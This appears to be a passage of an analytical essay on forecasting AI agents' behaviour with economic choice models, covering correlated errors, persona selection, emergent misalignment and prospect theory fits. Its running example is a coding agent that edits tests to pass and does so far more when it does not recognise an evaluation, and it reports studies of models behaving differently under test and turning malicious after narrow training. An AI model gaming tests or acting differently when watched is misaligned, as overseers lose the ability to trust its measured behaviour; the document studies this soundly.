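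Hadfield and Koh add that experiments on AI agents are cheap, and that researchers can make the stakes match those of real work. They are less hopeful about inspecting the systems, because developers keep their training data and procedures secret and smaller open models are poor guides to how larger ones behave. An outside programmer may therefore have to rely mostly on observing the agents' behaviour, which is plentiful.

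### Objectives that shift with the role

Models of human choice usually assign each person one stable utility function. People behave differently at home and at work, but they carry their memories and commitments from one to the other. An operator can change an AI agent's role with one sentence in its instructions, and the utilities fitted to the agent's choices shift with the role and the surrounding task.

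A natural replacement is a separate utility function for each role, with a probability that the agent is acting in it:

P(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × π(a | x, u_r).

Here p(r | x) is the probability of role r in situation x, and u_r is that role's utility function. Suppose the coding agent acts as a careful engineer, who pursues W, in 70% of runs and as somebody rushing to finish, who pursues easy passes (P), in the other 30%. At β = 2, it edits the test in about 23% of runs. If a new prompt stresses the deadline and swaps these probabilities, the agent edits the test in about 41% of runs, though neither utility function has changed. The programmer would then do better to study how the prompt changes the role probabilities than to refit the utility functions.

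Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that an agent might deliberately change its own preferences. For example, an agent that will have to bargain tomorrow might best serve its current objective by becoming harder to please. A model with fixed roles wouldn't cover this.

### Limits that somebody else sets

Models of bounded rationality treat a person's limits as traits of that person. A person's memory and attention change slowly, and someone who is careful with one kind of calculation is probably careful with similar ones.

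The operator sets many of a coding agent's limits and can change them quickly by paying for more reasoning, allowing more tool use, or switching to a cheaper model. A forecast therefore needs the current settings as an input, and a β fitted last month may no longer describe the system in use.

An agent's competence is also uneven in ways that a person's seldom is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention language models that can do advanced mathematics but claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. We would expect a person who said this to be bad at mathematics in general. An earlier draft of Hadfield and Koh's chapter cites tests of maximising a firm's profit, in which almost all the language models did barely better than guessing. Those models are now old, but models from about the same time scored almost perfectly on revealed-preference tests, so consistent choices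 did not indicate competence at economics.

Even the format of a question can change a model's fitted β. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked language models to choose between lotteries, either stating the probabilities or showing a list of past results. When GPT-4.1 chose between possible gains, its fitted β was 205 with stated probabilities. With past results it was 0.01, which means its choices were practically random. A programmer should therefore fit β separately for each kind of task and each way of presenting it, and expect the fitted values to be wrong for new tasks and formats.

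### Copies that fail together

Modellers often assume that different people's errors are independent. Under that assumption, if three reviewers each miss a bad edit 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one AI reviewer have the same training, so they tend to miss the same edits.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on 50 questions. The errors of two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

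N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while an agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

Suppose the three AI reviewers behave identically in 68% of cases and err independently in the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.68, and all three miss the bad edit about 14% of the time, 17 times as often as independent reviewers would.

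To represent correlated errors among copies of an AI system, the modeller can split the random error in each action's utility into a part that all copies share in a given situation and a part that each run draws afresh. Repeated runs average out only the second part. The correlation between the copies' errors shows the relative size of the two parts. It is 1 if the system always fails the same half of the questions, and 0 if it has an even chance of failing each question.

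Some of this correlation would appear in people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither depends on the other. So whether copies agree "too much" depends on the baseline. One way to account for difficulty, used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong.

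Shared errors matter most when many firms use the same agent. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices can still reflect what people want when shopping agents make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent and cancel out, and no single buyer has much effect on prices. If copies of one agent all favour the same marketplace, their mistakes don't cancel out, and prices can stop reflecting what people want.

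### An agent that recognises a test

People often behave better when someone is watching, but an experimenter can sometimes hide an experiment's purpose from them or use records of choices they made elsewhere. An AI agent, however, may be able to tell from the prompt alone that it is being tested.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a version of the language model Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. The documents said that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during evaluations. The trained model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it. The researchers produced this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model can act differently in tests, but not how often ordinary models do.

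Suppose the coding agent recognises 80% of the programmer's test runs as tests. It edits the test file in 2% of those runs and 55% of the others. The programmer sees edits in about 13% of test runs, but the agent edits the file in 55% of runs in real use, where it never suspects a test. Running more tests would make the programmer's 13% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 55%.

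The sample therefore can't represent real use unless the model of the agent includes, as part of the situation, the agent's belief that it is in a test. The programmer then needs one estimate for when the agent believes it is in a test and another for when it believes it is in real use, along with records from real use to check the estimates against. It may also be possible to detect the belief inside the system. According to Marks and colleagues, before Anthropic releases an AI model, it monitors the model's internal activity for signs that the model thinks it is being evaluated.

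### Guessing without shared experience

We are good at guessing what other people want because we also get hungry, tired and embarrassed. If a colleague edits a failing test at midnight, we suspect she is tired and hardly consider that she might want the program to fail. This shared background gives us the kind of assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong showed we can't get from observation.

Human psychology may mislead us about AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, so firms have to watch for shirking, but a developer could in principle design an agent's reward to prevent it. But the models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested tended to avoid tedium, much as people do. The programmer's prior should reflect both the agent's training reward and the large amount of human writing it was trained on, which may give it some human psychology.

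### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build a general account on this last point, though they say the general idea isn't new. They published the account in February 2026 on the blog of their employer, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is therefore a developer's view of its own kind of product, and much of the evidence about behaviour concerns Claude.

A language model first learns to predict text. To continue a story or a forum argument, it has to model the people involved, including what they believe and want. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. Further training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. On this view, it is reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as we would to a character in a novel, but it may be a mistake to attribute them to the language model.

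The persona selection model also predicts that training the Assistant on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response.

The main evidence is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Nothing in the code required this, but someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

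An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. Without being asked, a careful Assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the answers would have been no evidence of malice. This matches what researchers have found. When they trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. (Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this theory, in which training is nothing but such updating, too strong for the evidence.)

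Models' internal activity provides further evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which one pattern of internal activity largely controlled emergent misalignment and also occurred when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers.

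If a developer accidentally rewards the coding agent for editing tests, objective P predicts that the agent will take more easy passes wherever they are available. The persona selection model instead predicts that the agent may become more like a person who cheats, so it might also lie about its progress, even though lying wouldn't help it pass.

### What else might drive an assistant

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything. They compare several views of what else could be at work:

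| View | What else could shape behaviour | Does knowing the Assistant suffice for prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with goals: the language model only runs the simulation | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | Only if it stays in character |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a mask) | The language model itself, with goals unlike a person's | No |

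They illustrate the router with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. A developer trains the system to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The system could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither persona lies, so an observer who checked each persona for dishonesty would find none.

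One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's message, it chose the result that assigned the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two results near-even odds across 50 versions of the message. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The language model might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the matter.

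Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their account will last. Neural networks have learned to play Go better than any person without seeing human games, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without personas. As developers do more training of that kind on language models, the Assistant persona may explain less of the models' behaviour. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but they had not measured it.

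A more serious difficulty is that the account is hard to refute. When an assistant behaves like a person, Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for the account. When it says 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest the language model is trying to simulate a competent Assistant but lacks the ability. This may well be true, but an observer can defend any account of an agent's aims by attributing whatever behaviour contradicts it to the agent's limits.

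Studies of emergent misalignment from outside Anthropic only partly support the account. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of bad example. Some of the models that then behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might, but others described themselves as aligned. Vetter and colleagues found that training text with a relevant meaning was not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of a language model was also important. If training only taught the model what sort of character it was playing, we might expect the meaning to matter most.

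*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. This would fit the contradictory self-descriptions that Graham and colleagues got from a version of GPT-4.1. If this explanation is right, a forecaster should expect such a model to behave erratically, whereas a model that had adopted a villainous persona would be fairly predictable.

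### Prospect theory for people and for language models

If assistants behave like people, models of human bias should fit them. The best-known is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It values a gain of x at x^σ and a loss of x at −λ × x^σ. If λ is 2, a loss counts for twice as much as an equal gain. Another parameter, γ, distorts the probabilities, and a γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight.

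In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory to seven language models' choices between lotteries. An earlier study of people estimated λ at 2.63. Among the models, λ ranged from 0.01, which means ignoring losses almost entirely, to 4.00 for GPT-5-Mini. The theory fitted two of the seven models too poorly for their estimates to be meaningful. For instance, its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B missed the observed choice frequencies by an average of 33 percentage points.

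Their choice rule also fixes β at 1, so the fit can account for erratic choices only by changing the other parameters, and some of the apparent attitudes to risk may be noise. They told the two reasoning models, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values, which those models might otherwise have done.

Ge and colleagues made a more direct comparison, giving the same lotteries to 20 language models and 360 people. They replaced λ with separate values of β for gains and losses, neither of which could exceed 1,000. With stated probabilities, the results included:

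| Who chose | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses | Correlation of fitted and actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |

Going by σ and γ, GPT-5.1 looks like a person who chooses more consistently, but the choices themselves suggest otherwise. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff, while the leading reasoning models' choices had correlations between 0.86 and 1. None of the leading models' choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning, were slightly more like people than reasoning models were, but framing a question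 as a gain or a loss affected them more than it affected people.

The parameters are also unstable. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard version of prospect theory to the same human choices, σ fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and γ from 0.79 to 0.13, though both versions fitted about equally well. They advise against reading the values as precise estimates. The human β for losses is especially hard to interpret because they pooled everyone's answers. A value near zero could mean that each person chose at random, or that people had firm preferences that differed from one another. A language model's β describes repeated answers from one system, so the same number can mean different things in the two rows.

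For a reasoning model, maximising expected payoff is a better first guess than prospect theory, at least in simple lotteries with stated odds. Researchers need to measure a conversational model's choices separately, because its departures from rational choice may not resemble those of people. This is why *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) sorts language models' answers into rational, human-like and other.

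### The same bias for different reasons

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that prospect theory does apply to language models, because they absorb human judgement along with human language. If so, the behaviour the theory predicts depends on the context of a decision, as it often does in people, and tests that use bare lotteries may miss it.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested for this kind of context effect with 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, dearer one. According to the theory they used, a person values a product at

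α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

and the setting changes the weights. A jar of jam in a farm shop seems like a treat, so quality counts for more. In a convenience store it is a staple, and price counts for more.

All 12 language models chose the better product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat than when it seemed routine, on average more than twice as often. But when the researchers varied prices and quality to estimate the weight the models put on each, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both of the shifts that the theory predicts for people, close to the quarter expected if each shift were a coin toss. This comparison depends on the theory of human choice being right. Still, a forecaster who inferred a human mechanism from the human-like choices would probably mispredict how a model responds to a price rise.

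*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) assigned two small language models characters of different ages and genders. In studies of people, attitudes to risk vary with age and gender, but the models' fitted attitudes to risk and loss did not change as those studies would predict. Larger models may play such characters better, but a model that talks like a particular person evidently won't always choose as that person would.

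Yechiam and Tarabeih looked for the source of the biases. They told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen about two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits, although people would prefer 12 to 11 of either currency. In other sessions, the researchers showed the models one of three scientific reviews of loss aversion, with λ estimates of 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. The models showed more loss aversion when the review reported a higher λ, even though the reviews described loss aversion as a bias.

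The prompts in that last experiment included an instruction to use only the information provided, which encourages copying. The currency prompts, as Yechiam and Tarabeih describe them, had no such instruction. Both models are also old. But if newer agents behave similarly, a bias fitted in one setting may depend more on the text the agent is reading than on the agent itself. The coding agent could then be more likely to edit the test after reading a complaint in the repository that most engineers just edit it.
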